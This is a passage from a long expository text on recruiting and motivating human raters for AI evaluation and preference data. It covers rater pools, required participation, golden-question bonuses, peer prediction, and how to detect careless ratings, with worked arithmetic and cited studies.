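The best place to start is with how long a check takes. If raters can run both median functions at the press of a button, the company loses little by requiring a response to every item, provided that "can't tell" is one of the choices. The company can withhold that choice until the rater has run the test. When a tool runs the test, raters can't cite a lack of expertise as a reason not to check, and a requirement is most likely to encourage checks that are quick.

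When checks take many minutes or depend on knowledge that most raters lack, the company should let raters refer items to a specialist and pay them for the time they spend reading. If no specialist is available, it should let raters leave the item blank. A ban on skipping would mostly produce guesses, because raters on a ten-minute timer can't realistically increase their checking to the required level, which is 69 percent or more in the example above. The company can pay somebody by the hour to check a random sample of the blanks and learn what the ratings are missing and whether raters are giving up too easily.

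How much harm a blank does depends on how the data will be used. For training a reward model, a missing comparison usually does less harm than a guess that favours the longer answer, and the developer can often replace the item with another on the same subject. The developer should leave out "can't tell" ratings. If two raters choose A and eight can't tell, counting each "can't tell" as half a vote for each answer would turn a 2–0 result into 6–4, as if the raters had found the answers nearly equal. "Equally good" ratings are different because the rater has judged the answers and found no difference.

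An evaluation can't drop its hard items so easily, because the score is supposed to cover them. If medical questions make up a fifth of what users ask, they should make up a fifth of the evaluation, even if a specialist has to rate every one. If that is too expensive, a specialist can rate a random sample of the skipped items, and the company can weight the results to represent the rest. In the chatbot example, rating ten of the 20 medical questions would be enough to show that the score of 90 percent was too high.

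## Choosing whom to ask and how many

A pharmacist can check the paracetamol answer in a few minutes, while most other raters have to look up every claim. When a company chooses its raters, it decides whose judgment it collects and, to a large extent, how long the checking takes.

| Pool | What members know | Effort of checking | Why they take part | Whom they represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General contractors | A little about many subjects | High on technical items | Wages | People who take this kind of work |
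| Paid specialists | One field in depth | Low within that field | Higher wages, sometimes interest | Their profession |
| Employees | The product and its purpose | Low on questions about the product | Salary, or an order from a manager | The company |
| Users | What they wanted from their own question | Low if they need the answer anyway | To get a better answer | People who use the product |
| Volunteers | Varies widely | Depends on the questions they bring | Curiosity or fun | Enthusiasts |
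| People drawn by lot | What the public knows | High without a briefing | A fee or a sense of duty | The public, if most accept |

These are tendencies, and a company can change some of them, for instance by briefing a panel or giving contractors better sources.

### Who rates and how hard they try

A requirement can change both how much each person checks and who rates. Suppose a hospital with 40 nurses and 60 office workers wants its staff to rate a chatbot that answers patients' questions. Nurses are right 95 percent of the time when they check and 70 percent when they don't. Office workers are right 70 percent of the time when they check but only 40 percent when they don't, because they then judge answers by appearance.

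When rating is optional, all the nurses take part but only ten office workers do. The hospital then makes rating compulsory, and everyone checks more than before.

| | Rating optional | Rating required |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses who rate | 40 | 40 |
| Share of items nurses check | 50% | 60% |
| Nurses' accuracy | 82.5% | 85% |
| Office workers who rate | 10 | 60 |
| Share of items office workers check | 20% | 30% |
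| Office workers' accuracy | 46% | 49% |
| Informed share of all ratings | 44% | 42% |
| Average accuracy | 75.2% | 63.4% |

Average accuracy fell by almost 12 points although both groups became more accurate. If the original 50 raters had checked more and nobody else had joined, accuracy would have risen by 2.6 points to 77.8 percent. Adding the 50 office workers lowered it by 14.4 points from that level. If the hospital takes the majority answer of three randomly chosen raters, it will be right about 70 percent of the time instead of 85.

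The change in who rates can also raise accuracy. If the nurses were too busy to volunteer and the optional pool had ten nurses and 40 office workers, the requirement would raise average accuracy from 53.3 to 63.4 percent. A company therefore needs to know who doesn't volunteer when rating is optional, and why.

The trial proposed earlier can't test this, because it assigns rules to people who have already agreed to rate. The hospital could first ask all its staff whether they want to take part, then require a random half to do so and let the rest choose. Comparing the willing people in the two halves would show how the requirement affects effort. The ratings of unwilling people in the required half would show what the requirement adds to the pool.

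### General contractors and specialists

General raters often disagree with each other and with experts. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, had 468 workers from the recruitment site Prolific assess 900 responses, with about five workers per response. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, a worker's agreement with the mean score of the others averaged only 0.32, even though the workers faced attention checks and had to explain the problems they found.

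The researchers read cases in which the workers disagreed with a language model that scored the same responses, and tended to side with the model. They suggest that the workers may have known too little about the subject or spent too little time on the task. Specialists would help if the workers lacked knowledge, but if time was the problem, giving the workers more of it might be enough.

General raters can also err in the same direction. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with trained experts and found a median agreement of 0.33. The crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities they rated. Hiring more crowd workers would make the averages more precise but would not remove this inflation.

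The experts weren't necessarily right, though. They applied formal frameworks for empathic communication, while the crowd workers may have judged how the reply would make them feel. A company that wants to know whether a reply follows good counselling practice should ask experts, but one that wants to know whether people find it comforting has reason to ask ordinary people. Experts don't always agree with each other either. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged emotional support from language models, and their agreement was 0.80 on how much the support soothed the user but only 0.40 on a quality labelled "Endorse."

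A company might also ask whether it needs general raters at all. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, for 11 of 14 research papers, a panel of language models came closer than crowd workers to the classifications made by the papers' human coders. The task was to classify research material, with a sample of 20 texts per paper. A language model that judges chatbots instead may share their faults, so the company would still need people to check some of the model's ratings.

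A specialist who works faster than a generalist can cost less per answer, despite higher pay. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that jobs filled by Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, pay $105 an hour on average. Generalists who look for errors in AI search results get $50 an hour, and a psychiatry expert can get up to $350. A generalist who needs 13.5 minutes for the paracetamol answer would cost $11.25 at $50 an hour. A specialist who needs 5.5 minutes would cost $9.63 at $105 an hour, but $32.08 at $350.

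A specialist costs less per rating when the ratio of specialist to generalist wages is smaller than the ratio of generalist to specialist times. Here the generalist takes about 2.5 times as long, so the specialist is cheaper below about $123 an hour. On the travel itineraries, expertise saves little reading time, so the company would mostly be paying for a different opinion.

Specialists are also the contractors for whom a ban on skipping should do the least harm, because they can check answers in their own field quickly. A cardiologist who must rate an answer about tax law has no such advantage over a general rater, but is paid more.

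### How companies recruited in 2025 and 2026

Several large programmes moved from general raters towards specialists. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale AI, a supplier of training data, started with many contractors who labelled text and images, then gradually recruited better-paid people with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications. Even so, OpenAI was giving more of its work to newer suppliers such as Mercor.

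Elon Musk's company xAI shifted abruptly toward specialists in September 2025. It laid off 500 of the people who trained its chatbot Grok and told them in an email that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions," according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. When Reuters asked about the layoffs, the company pointed to a post in which it promised to expand its specialist team tenfold, according to Engadget.

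Demand for specialists has not risen everywhere since then. xAI recruited accountants, scientists and comedians in the first months of 2026 but had paused this hiring by June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). A few days later, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described a team that still had hundreds of experts. The 2025 layoffs at GlobalLogic had already affected Google's "super raters." Goreja (2025) reports in Business Standard that Google began building this team in 2023 with writers, teachers and other specialists.

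Mercor was still paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each, or little more than an hour of work a day at an average of $105 an hour, so many of these specialists probably fit the work around other jobs.

Bianet reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 percent of applicants. Applicants to such platforms have a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses the technical depth of their answers and their speech patterns. The interview may identify people who know their field, but it can't show whether they will open the sources on their two hundredth item. These accounts also cover people who write problems and examples for AI systems, so they don't show how many specialists spend their time rating.

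### Volunteers

The best-known volunteer raters are visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website that turns their votes into a widely cited ranking of language models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and can continue the conversation before voting. The visitor can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad." The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

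Hiding the models' names keeps reputation out of the judgment, but it may also act as a mild requirement to vote, since a curious visitor has to vote to learn which model wrote which answer. Clicking any of the four buttons reveals the names, and none of the buttons means "I can't tell."

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) suggests that some visitors vote apathetically because they have no incentive to take care. It also explains that such votes are hard to find because, when two answers are about equally good, a careful visitor's choice can look as arbitrary as a careless one. The researchers recommend asking for written reasons, which would discourage apathetic voters but probably some careful ones too.

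Volunteers need a reason to take part. In *GameArena* (2024), researchers asked people to try both Chatbot Arena and the researchers' own site, which uses games to test how language models reason. Only 45 percent enjoyed voting on Chatbot Arena, while over 70 percent liked the games. The researchers were testing their own product, and enjoyment doesn't measure checking. Still, if fewer than half enjoy comparing answers, those who keep coming back are an unusual group. They may know more about chatbots than most users and ask harder or stranger questions.

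The group of voters also changes over time. If a model's score falls from one month to the next, existing voters may have become stricter, or stricter people may have joined. A site can tell these explanations apart only if it can recognise returning voters.

### Ordinary users

Users ask questions that no hired rater could cover, but it is hard to tell which users read the answers. A company can't easily plant golden questions among requests that users write themselves. Cai and Li therefore propose a method that needs only a record of each user's choices.

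The company shows answers from two different models, one of which is known to be better overall. Let $\mu$ be the share of comparisons in which careful judges prefer the stronger model, A. Each user has an attentiveness $\eta$ between 0, for someone who always flips a coin, and 1, for someone who always chooses carefully. The user then picks A with probability

$$P(\text{A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

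If $\mu$ is 0.8, a fully attentive user picks A 80 percent of the time, and one who chooses at random picks it 50 percent of the time. A user who picks A in 65 of 100 comparisons has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. Engineers or language experts can estimate $\mu$ by judging a few dozen comparisons themselves.

A single user's record is short, so the method also uses everyone else's. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness is distributed among users, and combines that guess with each user's choices to estimate that user's attentiveness. It then adjusts the distribution to fit those estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. This procedure is called expectation maximisation. Cai and Li prove that it finds the true distribution given enough users and choices, if $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone.

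The researchers tested it on 400 simulated users, who each made 50 comparisons. The attentive choices came from an existing reward model, and the rest were coin flips. The researchers trained one language model by DPO on all the choices and another on choices from only the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive. The win rates below compare each trained model with the same model before this training.

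| Source of the requests | Simulated users | Win rate, all users | Win rate, most attentive 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80% nearly always attentive, 20% mostly careless | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness spread around 0.75 | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% nearly always attentive, 20% mostly careless | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness spread around 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

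Filtering helped in all four cases, though only slightly in the last. When more users were careless, removing more of them worked better, but removing too many left too little data to train on.

The two models also have to differ by the right amount. When they were the same model, $\mu$ was 0.5, attentive and careless users made the same choices on average, and filtering had no effect. When $\mu$ was 0.98, careless users were easy to spot, but many of the losing answers were so poor that the language model learned less from them. A medium gap produces better training data but less accurate estimates of users' attentiveness. For a user whose attentiveness is 0.5, a direct estimate from 50 comparisons would typically be off by about 0.13 if $\mu$ is 0.98 and by about 0.29 if $\mu$ is 0.74.

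The simulated users behaved as the method assumes, but real users may not. Suppose careful judges prefer the stronger model 80 percent of the time, and its answers are also longer 80 percent of the time. A user who always picks the longer answer without reading it will look perfectly attentive. The company could test for this by looking separately at pairs in which the weaker model wrote the longer answer.

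Careful users can also get a low attentiveness estimate. If someone asks only easy questions, on which careful judges would prefer A just 60 percent of the time, the formula with $\mu$ at 0.8 gives that user an attentiveness of one third. Filtering would then remove people because of what they ask or what they like. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar requests, which would help with differences in what people ask but not with unusual tastes.

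The method could still help a company that is considering making users choose between responses before they can continue a conversation. The company could estimate raters' attentiveness before and after the change. A shift among people who already rated would reflect a change in their effort. Low estimates among people who had previously ignored the comparison would reflect the change in who rates.

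### People drawn by lot

Volunteers and users choose themselves, so neither group represents everyone a system affects. A council that wants to know how its chatbot should answer people who complain about their neighbours could instead select residents at random, pay them for a day and brief them on the law before they rate sample answers. They would need the briefing because a random group knows no more than the public does. For the same reason, random selection is a poor way to find raters for tasks that need expertise, such as checking a paracetamol dose.

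Drawing names at random doesn't produce a random panel if most people decline. If the council invites 1,000 residents and 50 accept, those 50 are volunteers. The council can choose among them so that the panel matches the town in age, sex and education, but not in how much people care about neighbours or chatbots.

A legal duty to serve, as on a jury, would bring in many people who wouldn't otherwise take part, including some who don't want to read the answers. Judging by the voters in the Vienna experiment, people may also be less motivated to check when they haven't asked to take part. Letting panel members choose which topics they rate might preserve some motivation, but it would bring back part of the self-selection.

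Panel size involves a similar tradeoff. If the town is evenly divided, the share of a random panel of 12 that favors one answer will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, compared with five for a panel of 100. But members of a small panel have more reason to think their vote counts. They can also question an expert and ask each other what they noticed, which is harder in a group of 100.

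### How many raters to ask about each item

When raters make independent errors, a majority is more reliable than one person, as long as each rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

| Raters per item | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 3 | 78% | 43% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
| 9 | 90% | 38% |

Raters who look at the same screen often make the same mistake. The earlier adjustment for several items by one rater works here too. If the errors of any two raters on an item have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ ratings are worth only this many independent ones:

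$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.2 between raters, five raters are worth 2.8 independent ones and 20 are worth 4.2. No number of raters would be worth more than five independent ones. Money for a sixth or seventh rater might be better spent on raters from a different pool, who are less likely to have the same blind spots.

Raters can also check less when there are more of them. In a larger group, each vote is less likely to decide the joint result, and people who care about that result have a reason to free ride on others. In the Cologne experiment, members of required groups of seven checked less often than members of required groups of three, and both sizes chose correctly about 69 percent of the time. If the larger groups had checked as often as the smaller ones, they would have been right about 74 percent of the time, so the drop in checking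 offset most of the gain expected from the four extra votes.

Unlike those voters, who shared a prize, a contractor whose pay depends only on the quality of their own ratings has no such reason to check less when others rate the same item. Liu and colleagues study contracts of this kind, in which the company inspects a sample of each rater's work and pays a bonus based on the result. The bonus doesn't depend on how many other people rate the item. Contractors on a flat wage have no reason to free ride either, but only because their pay gives them no reason to check in the first place.

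The protection is weaker if the company pays a bonus for the accuracy of the whole team. It can also weaken if the company spreads the same amount of inspection over more people. An expert who can review 1,000 ratings can inspect ten from each of 100 raters, but only two from each of 500. Two ratings are little evidence of how carefully someone works, so a bonus based on them would depend mostly on luck.

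A company can vary how many people it asks about each item. If it wants the majority of three, it can ask two raters first and bring in a third only when they disagree. This always gives the same result as asking all three. When each rater is independently right 70 percent of the time, the first two agree on 58 percent of items, so the company needs an average of 2.42 ratings per item instead of three. If it wants comparable ratings, it shouldn't tell the third rater about the disagreement, because someone who knows their vote will decide the result has an unusually good reason to check.

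## Paying raters and testing them with known answers

Contractors who care only about pay need a financial reason to check, and a company can give them one by testing some of their answers and tying pay to the results. Any such test is noisy because careful raters sometimes make mistakes and guessers are sometimes right. A noisier test requires a larger reward to motivate checking.

### Two conditions for a contract

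Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The company (the principal) wants careful work but can't see whether the rater (the agent) is doing it, so it pays for something it can see, such as correct answers to golden questions.

Let $W_{\text{check}}$ be the expected pay of a rater who checks, $W_{\text{guess}}$ the expected pay of one who guesses, and $c$ the cost of checking. Let $U_0$ be what the rater would get by turning the work down. The company gets informed ratings only if

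$$W_{\text{check}} - c \geq U_0$$

$$W_{\text{check}} - c \geq W_{\text{guess}}$$

The first condition, individual rationality, means the job must be worth taking for someone who does it properly. The second, incentive compatibility, means checking must pay better than slacking.

A requirement to take part lowers $U_0$. An employee who must rate or leave the company loses more by refusing than someone who is free to decline, so more people accept the work. But $U_0$ doesn't appear in the second condition, because people who have accepted are choosing between checking and guessing, and both satisfy the requirement. Under a flat wage, $W_{\text{check}}$ equals $W_{\text{guess}}$. The second condition then becomes $-c \geq 0$, which is false whenever checking takes effort, so the requirement alone gives a paid rater no reason to check.

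Compulsion can make a difference if the company also tests raters and dismisses those who fail. Dismissed raters are left with $U_0$, so the lower $U_0$ is, the more raters have to lose by guessing. The threat of dismissal still depends on the test, and it can backfire if drafted employees would go back to their old jobs after failing, since they then have a reason to fail.

### How large a bonus has to be

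Suppose a check takes four minutes and raters value their time at $20 an hour, so each check costs them $1.33. Checking raises their accuracy from 50 to 90 percent. Golden questions make up 5 percent of the items, and raters can't tell which ones they are. If the company pays a bonus $B$ for each correct golden question, checking is worthwhile when

$$0.05 \times (0.9 - 0.5) \times B \geq 1.33$$

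Only one item in 20 counts toward the bonus, and a guesser would get half of those right, so on average only one check in 50 earns a bonus that guessing would have missed. The bonus must therefore be about $67, or 50 times the cost of a check.

A batch of 200 items contains ten golden questions, whose answers are already known. Checking the whole batch takes about 13 hours of a rater's time, worth $267. If the bonus is $67 for each golden question answered correctly, a rater who checks everything earns $600 in bonuses on average, and one who guesses earns $333 without doing any useful work.

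Companies can avoid most of this waste by judging the ten answers together. A guesser often gets a single golden question right but has only a 5 percent chance of getting at least eight of the ten right, compared with 93 percent for a rater who checks everything. The table shows the smallest bonus that makes checking all 200 items the rater's best choice under three payment rules.

| What earns a bonus | Size of bonus | Average payment for checking everything | Average payment for guessing |
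|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct golden question | $67 | $600 | $333 |
| At least eight of ten correct | $387 | $360 | $21 |
| Each correct golden question after the fifth | $79 | $315 | $48 |

Under the second rule, a $305 bonus would make checking every item better for raters than checking none. But they would do better still by checking about 94 percent, because a small drop in accuracy barely affects their chance of passing. The bonus must reach $387 to make the last few checks worthwhile. The third rule costs less because every additional correct answer pays, while guessers seldom get many more than five right.

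Ending a contract works like withholding a bonus. A rater who earns $3 an hour more than they could elsewhere and expects another 130 hours of work would lose about $390 by failing the test. The company then needs no separate bonus, but it must pay more than other employers would, because contractors who can find an equally good job the next day have little reason to fear dismissal.

### What more golden questions can achieve

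The single bonus for passing a test is also the main subject of a follow-up to *How Humans Help LLMs* by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They describe a rater's effort by a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. In one version, $\theta$ is the chance that the rater treats an item carefully instead of flipping a coin, as in the earlier paper. In another, it enters the Bradley–Terry model:

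$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When $\theta$ is 1, this is the usual model, and when it is 0, the rater picks either answer with equal probability. If A leads by 2.2 points, a fully committed rater picks it 90 percent of the time, while a rater whose $\theta$ is 0.5 picks it 75 percent of the time. The company estimates $\theta$ from the answers to $n$ golden questions. It pays each rater a base salary, plus a bonus if the rater's estimated $\theta$ is high enough.

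The researchers compare this contract with an ideal one in which the company can see $\theta$ and pay for it directly. They assume that raters dislike risk, so the company has to pay extra to make up for the uncertainty of the bonus. This leaves the company worse off than in the ideal case, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Going from 25 to 100 golden questions would cut the gap by about 58 percent. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the raters and the task, so a company can't use it to calculate how many golden questions it needs.

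Raters respond to a more accurate test by reducing their effort until they are only just above the pass mark, like the rater above who left out the last 6 percent of checks. To get the effort it wants, the company has to set the pass mark close to that level of effort, so some raters who do exactly what it wants will fail. If raters' effort were instead fixed and well above the pass mark, the chance of wrongly failing them would shrink exponentially as the company added golden questions.

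Graded pay closes the gap faster. Liu and colleagues show in *How Humans Help LLMs* that when pay rises in proportion to the average test result, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The same increase from 25 to 100 golden questions would cut it by 75 percent, and they prove that no contract can close the gap at a faster rate. But according to Liu, Cai and colleagues, the single bonus gives the company clearer control over how hard raters work, because raters aim for the pass mark.

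Liu and colleagues find that graded pay can match the ideal for raters who don't mind risk, no matter how few answers the company tests. In the batch of 200, the company could pay $67 for each correct golden question and subtract a fixed $333. A rater who checks everything would then average $267, exactly what the rater's time is worth, and a guesser would average zero. But a rater who got only four golden questions right would owe the company $67, and few people would accept such a contract. The third rule in the table avoids this by never letting the bonus fall below zero, which adds $48 to the cost of each batch.

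### Choosing questions and testing attention

Liu, Cai and colleagues say that golden questions should have certain answers, because a rater who gets an uncertain one wrong may only have a different opinion. The questions should also look like the ordinary items, because raters who can spot them can save their effort for them. They suggest using a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred.

Their method uses an existing reward model to find the pairs of responses where the model predicts people's preference with the most confidence. The researchers tested the method on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model's predictions for the 10 percent of pairs with the highest confidence matched the recorded preferences more than 90 percent of the time. They suggest that experts then review the selected pairs.

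A reward model may be most certain about pairs that are easy to judge by appearance, so experts should add some questions like the median item, where the faulty function looks better. The company also needs to replace golden questions regularly because raters can share the answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite earlier work on this kind of collusion.

Attention checks are easier to write because they need no expert answer. Raters who read the on-screen instruction to choose a particular response will pass, even if they never look anything up. The researchers compared such checks with golden questions in an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, who chose the safer of two responses to each of nine prompts. Two of the nine items were tests. Half the participants saw them as ordinary golden questions, and the other half saw the same two items with an added instruction to choose a particular response.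 Everyone could earn a bonus of half the base payment by getting both tests right.

| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven items, passed both tests | Accuracy on the other seven items, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Golden questions separated more accurate from less accurate raters by 11 percentage points, and attention checks by seven. This is weak evidence for the researchers' plausible conclusion that golden questions are better at identifying good raters. With 45 people in each half and seven ordinary items per person, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two gaps by about five points, more than the four observed.

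The experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone check more, because every participant was offered one. The raters who failed were still right more than 80 percent of the time. A rater who gets 90 percent of golden questions right has a 19 percent chance of missing at least one of two, so two questions are far too few to decide whether to keep someone.

Attentive people can fail attention checks. The researchers chose at random which response to tell people to mark as safer, so they sometimes picked the more harmful one, and a conscientious rater might have refused to follow the instruction.

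### When the company has no answer key

A company without known answers can have an expert rate a sample of the same items and count how often the rater agrees. This works well if the items have clear answers and badly if they don't. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a rater who is careful with probability $\eta$ agrees with the expert with probability

$$\frac{1 + \eta\,\bar{c}}{2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ measures how clear the items are to both of them. Suppose 90 percent of careful raters would prefer A, and the expert is also 90 percent likely to choose it. Then $\bar{c}$ is 0.64, and a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone flipping a coin. If both figures are 60 percent instead of 90, $\bar{c}$ is only 0.04, and the careful rater agrees just 52 percent of the time. By the usual standards of 5 percent significance and 80 percent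 power, about 17 items are enough to tell careful raters from coin flippers in the first case. It takes about 4,900 in the second.

Liu and colleagues estimate that, for three of the four real preference datasets they examined, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 of a rater's answers to judge that rater reliably. If a rater does 1,000 items a week, the company would be paying the expert to go over a tenth to half of a week's work. The researchers prefer to give raters some items twice and see whether they answer consistently.

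Peer prediction uses other raters in place of the expert. It scores a rater's answers against those of someone else who rated the same items. Simply paying for agreement would be a mistake, because two raters who always give the same answer would agree every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, therefore subtract the agreement that would be expected by chance. A rater's score on an item is

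$$R = A - \left[f_1 f_2 + (1 - f_1)(1 - f_2)\right]$$

where $A$ is 1 if the two raters agree and 0 if they don't. The shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ show how often each of them answers "yes" on other items that they don't have in common.

Suppose raters judge whether a function gives the correct result, and half the functions do. If both raters check and are right 90 percent of the time, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

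$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

Each rater answers "yes" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and the average score is 0.32. The paper's simplified formula gives half this value because it drops a factor of two. A rater who flips a coin scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. If both raters always answer "yes," they agree every time, but chance agreement is also 1, so they also score 0.

The company has to pay about $4.17 per point to make a $1.33 check worthwhile, since 0.32 × $4.17 is $1.33. This is far less than the $67 for a golden question because every item counts, not just one in 20. The company needs two ratings of each item, but it often wants those anyway.

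The scheme works only if raters expect each other to check. If the other rater checks half the time and guesses the rest, that rater is right 70 percent of the time. The average score of someone who always checks then falls to 0.16, worth 67 cents, which no longer covers the cost of a check. A rater who expects this won't check, which can lead others to stop checking too.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that everyone checking and answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. They also show that this equilibrium is essentially the only one if there is any chance that the other rater is a trusted person who checks. Both results assume that raters who make no effort learn nothing about the item.

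### Agreeing without checking

In practice, raters can see a lot without effort. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students grading each other's essays. A student can see at a glance how long an essay is, how it is laid out and roughly how many grammatical errors it contains. Students who all grade by length will agree with each other even if the grades are bad.

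In the code example, suppose half the functions have comments, regardless of whether the code works, and every rater answers "yes" when there are comments and "no" when there aren't. They agree on every item, while chance agreement is still 0.5, so each scores 0.5, more than the 0.32 they would score by checking the code. The company would pay them $2.08 an item for reporting whether a function has comments, which takes them no effort.

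Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every payment rule that uses only raters' own reports and doesn't depend on advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. Under any such rule, there are situations in which everyone earns more by reporting a cue that takes no effort to see than by checking. This is because the company can see only that the reports agree, not whether raters based them on checking or on the cue.

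Raters can now all ask the same chatbot, which gives them another common cue. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (a 2025 paper on crowd workers who answer with a language model) adapts peer prediction to this problem. Even without being paid to agree, the 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* readily adopted a model's suggestions on subjective tasks, and their labels as a group moved toward the model's.

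The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose is to compare a random share of the answers with those of a trusted evaluator, pay for agreement on these, and pay a flat amount for the rest. If $p$ is the share of answers that the evaluator checks, and $y$ the payment for a checked answer, effort is worthwhile when

$$p\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{rater checks}] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{rater uses the cue}]\right) \geq c$$

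This is the same condition as for golden questions. With a payment of $67 for each correct answer, the evaluator has to check 5 percent of items.

Gao and colleagues prove that, under every peer-prediction rule they know of, the company needs more trusted answers if it also uses peer prediction on the other items. Suppose the company pays $4.17 per point for peer prediction on items that the evaluator doesn't check, and all the other raters base their answers on whether there are comments. A rater who starts checking then gives up $2.08 on each of those items, because careful answers agree with the others only by chance. To make up for this loss and the $1.33 that checking costs the rater, the evaluator would have to check about 12 percent of items instead of 5.

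Dasgupta and Ghosh, however, argue that checking random answers against the truth is too wasteful at the scale needed to motivate effort. The two papers count different costs. Gao and colleagues minimise the number of trusted answers and assume that the size of the rewards doesn't matter, which is reasonable when the rewards are grades or points. A company pays in cash, so $67 a question matters, although judging a whole batch at once lowers the cost. Peer prediction is cheaper if raters share no easy cue. But AI outputs nearly always differ in length and layout, which are easy cues, so a company is safer relying on known answers and using agreement between raters only as a warning sign.

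Experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully and another in which they colluded on uninformative answers. They also report that their own system of flat rewards and occasional checks by teaching assistants worked well over three years in a large class. The rewards were grades, and students may have other reasons to care about grading, so contractors might respond differently.

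Matters of taste are harder still. If raters are paid for agreement, one who reads two travel itineraries and prefers the slower one has a reason to report what most people would say. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the Bayesian truth serum among ways to elicit subjective judgments truthfully. This method asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, so raters needn't be paid less for holding a minority view. But Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its guarantees depend on a very large number of people rating each item. Most companies collect only a few ratings per item.

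### Bonuses, penalties and honest disagreement

A bonus for passing and a penalty of the same size for failing give raters the same incentive to check, at least if they care only about money, because the second condition depends on the difference in pay between checking and guessing. The bonus and the penalty affect the first condition differently, because a bonus makes the job more attractive and a penalty makes it less so. If raters are free to leave, a company that introduces penalties must raise their basic pay or lose some of them. If raters must take part, the company can impose penalties without raising pay, and the raters bear the cost of a bad test.

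A test that looks accurate can still dismiss many careful raters. A rater who checks everything and is right 90 percent of the time has a 7 percent chance of getting fewer than eight of ten golden questions right. If one failed batch ends the contract, about half of such raters will lose their jobs within ten batches. If it takes two failed batches, about 15 percent will. The second rule still catches most people who guess, since 89 percent of them fail both of their first two batches.

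Raters who disagree with the answer key for good reason are worse off. Suppose a company uses golden questions on which only 80 percent of careful people choose the official answer. If disagreement is random, about a third of careful raters will fail each batch. But it probably isn't random. Someone whose background leads them to find certain jokes offensive will keep failing because they disagree with the official answers to the same kind of question. The company will lose that point of view from its data and may take the higher agreement among the remaining raters as a sign of quality.

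Harsh penalties can also discourage the raters who stay from reporting errors. A programmer who finds a real error in the expert's preferred answer must either report it or guess what the answer key says. The harsher the penalty for failing a test, the safer it is to go along with the expert. To counter this, the company can let raters challenge a result and pay them for challenges that succeed. It should also review any golden question that many otherwise accurate raters get wrong, because the error may be in the key.

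Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Harris in which positive incentives based on golden questions, which have known answers, made workers more accurate. That supports paying bonuses but doesn't show that penalties would work less well. The stronger argument for bonuses is that a careful rater who fails a test because its answer key is wrong loses some extra income instead of a job. A company can pay a graded bonus on every batch and dismiss raters only for repeated failures that someone has reviewed.

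Neither kind of incentive helps raters who can't do the checks. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that rewards for effort may disadvantage people with little time, few resources or little familiarity with the task. A rater who has ten minutes to check the paracetamol answer can look up only three of its five claims, however large the bonus. If careful raters often fail golden questions of that kind, the company should give raters more time before it changes the pay.

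## Finding uninformed ratings in the data and handling them

Golden questions test raters only on items whose answers the company already knows. For other items, the company has to look for signs in the data that a rater didn't check, such as very short rating times or different answers to a repeated item. All of these signs can have innocent explanations, and raters who must keep submitting ratings can learn to avoid most of them without checking anything.

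### Time and use of sources

The simplest sign of an uninformed rating is that it was submitted before anyone could have read the item. If two answers have 250 words each and a quick reader reads 300 words a minute, reading both takes 100 seconds. A rater who submits after 20 seconds almost certainly didn't finish them. Tamber and colleagues tracked rating times for their privacy dataset and removed clearly rushed ratings.

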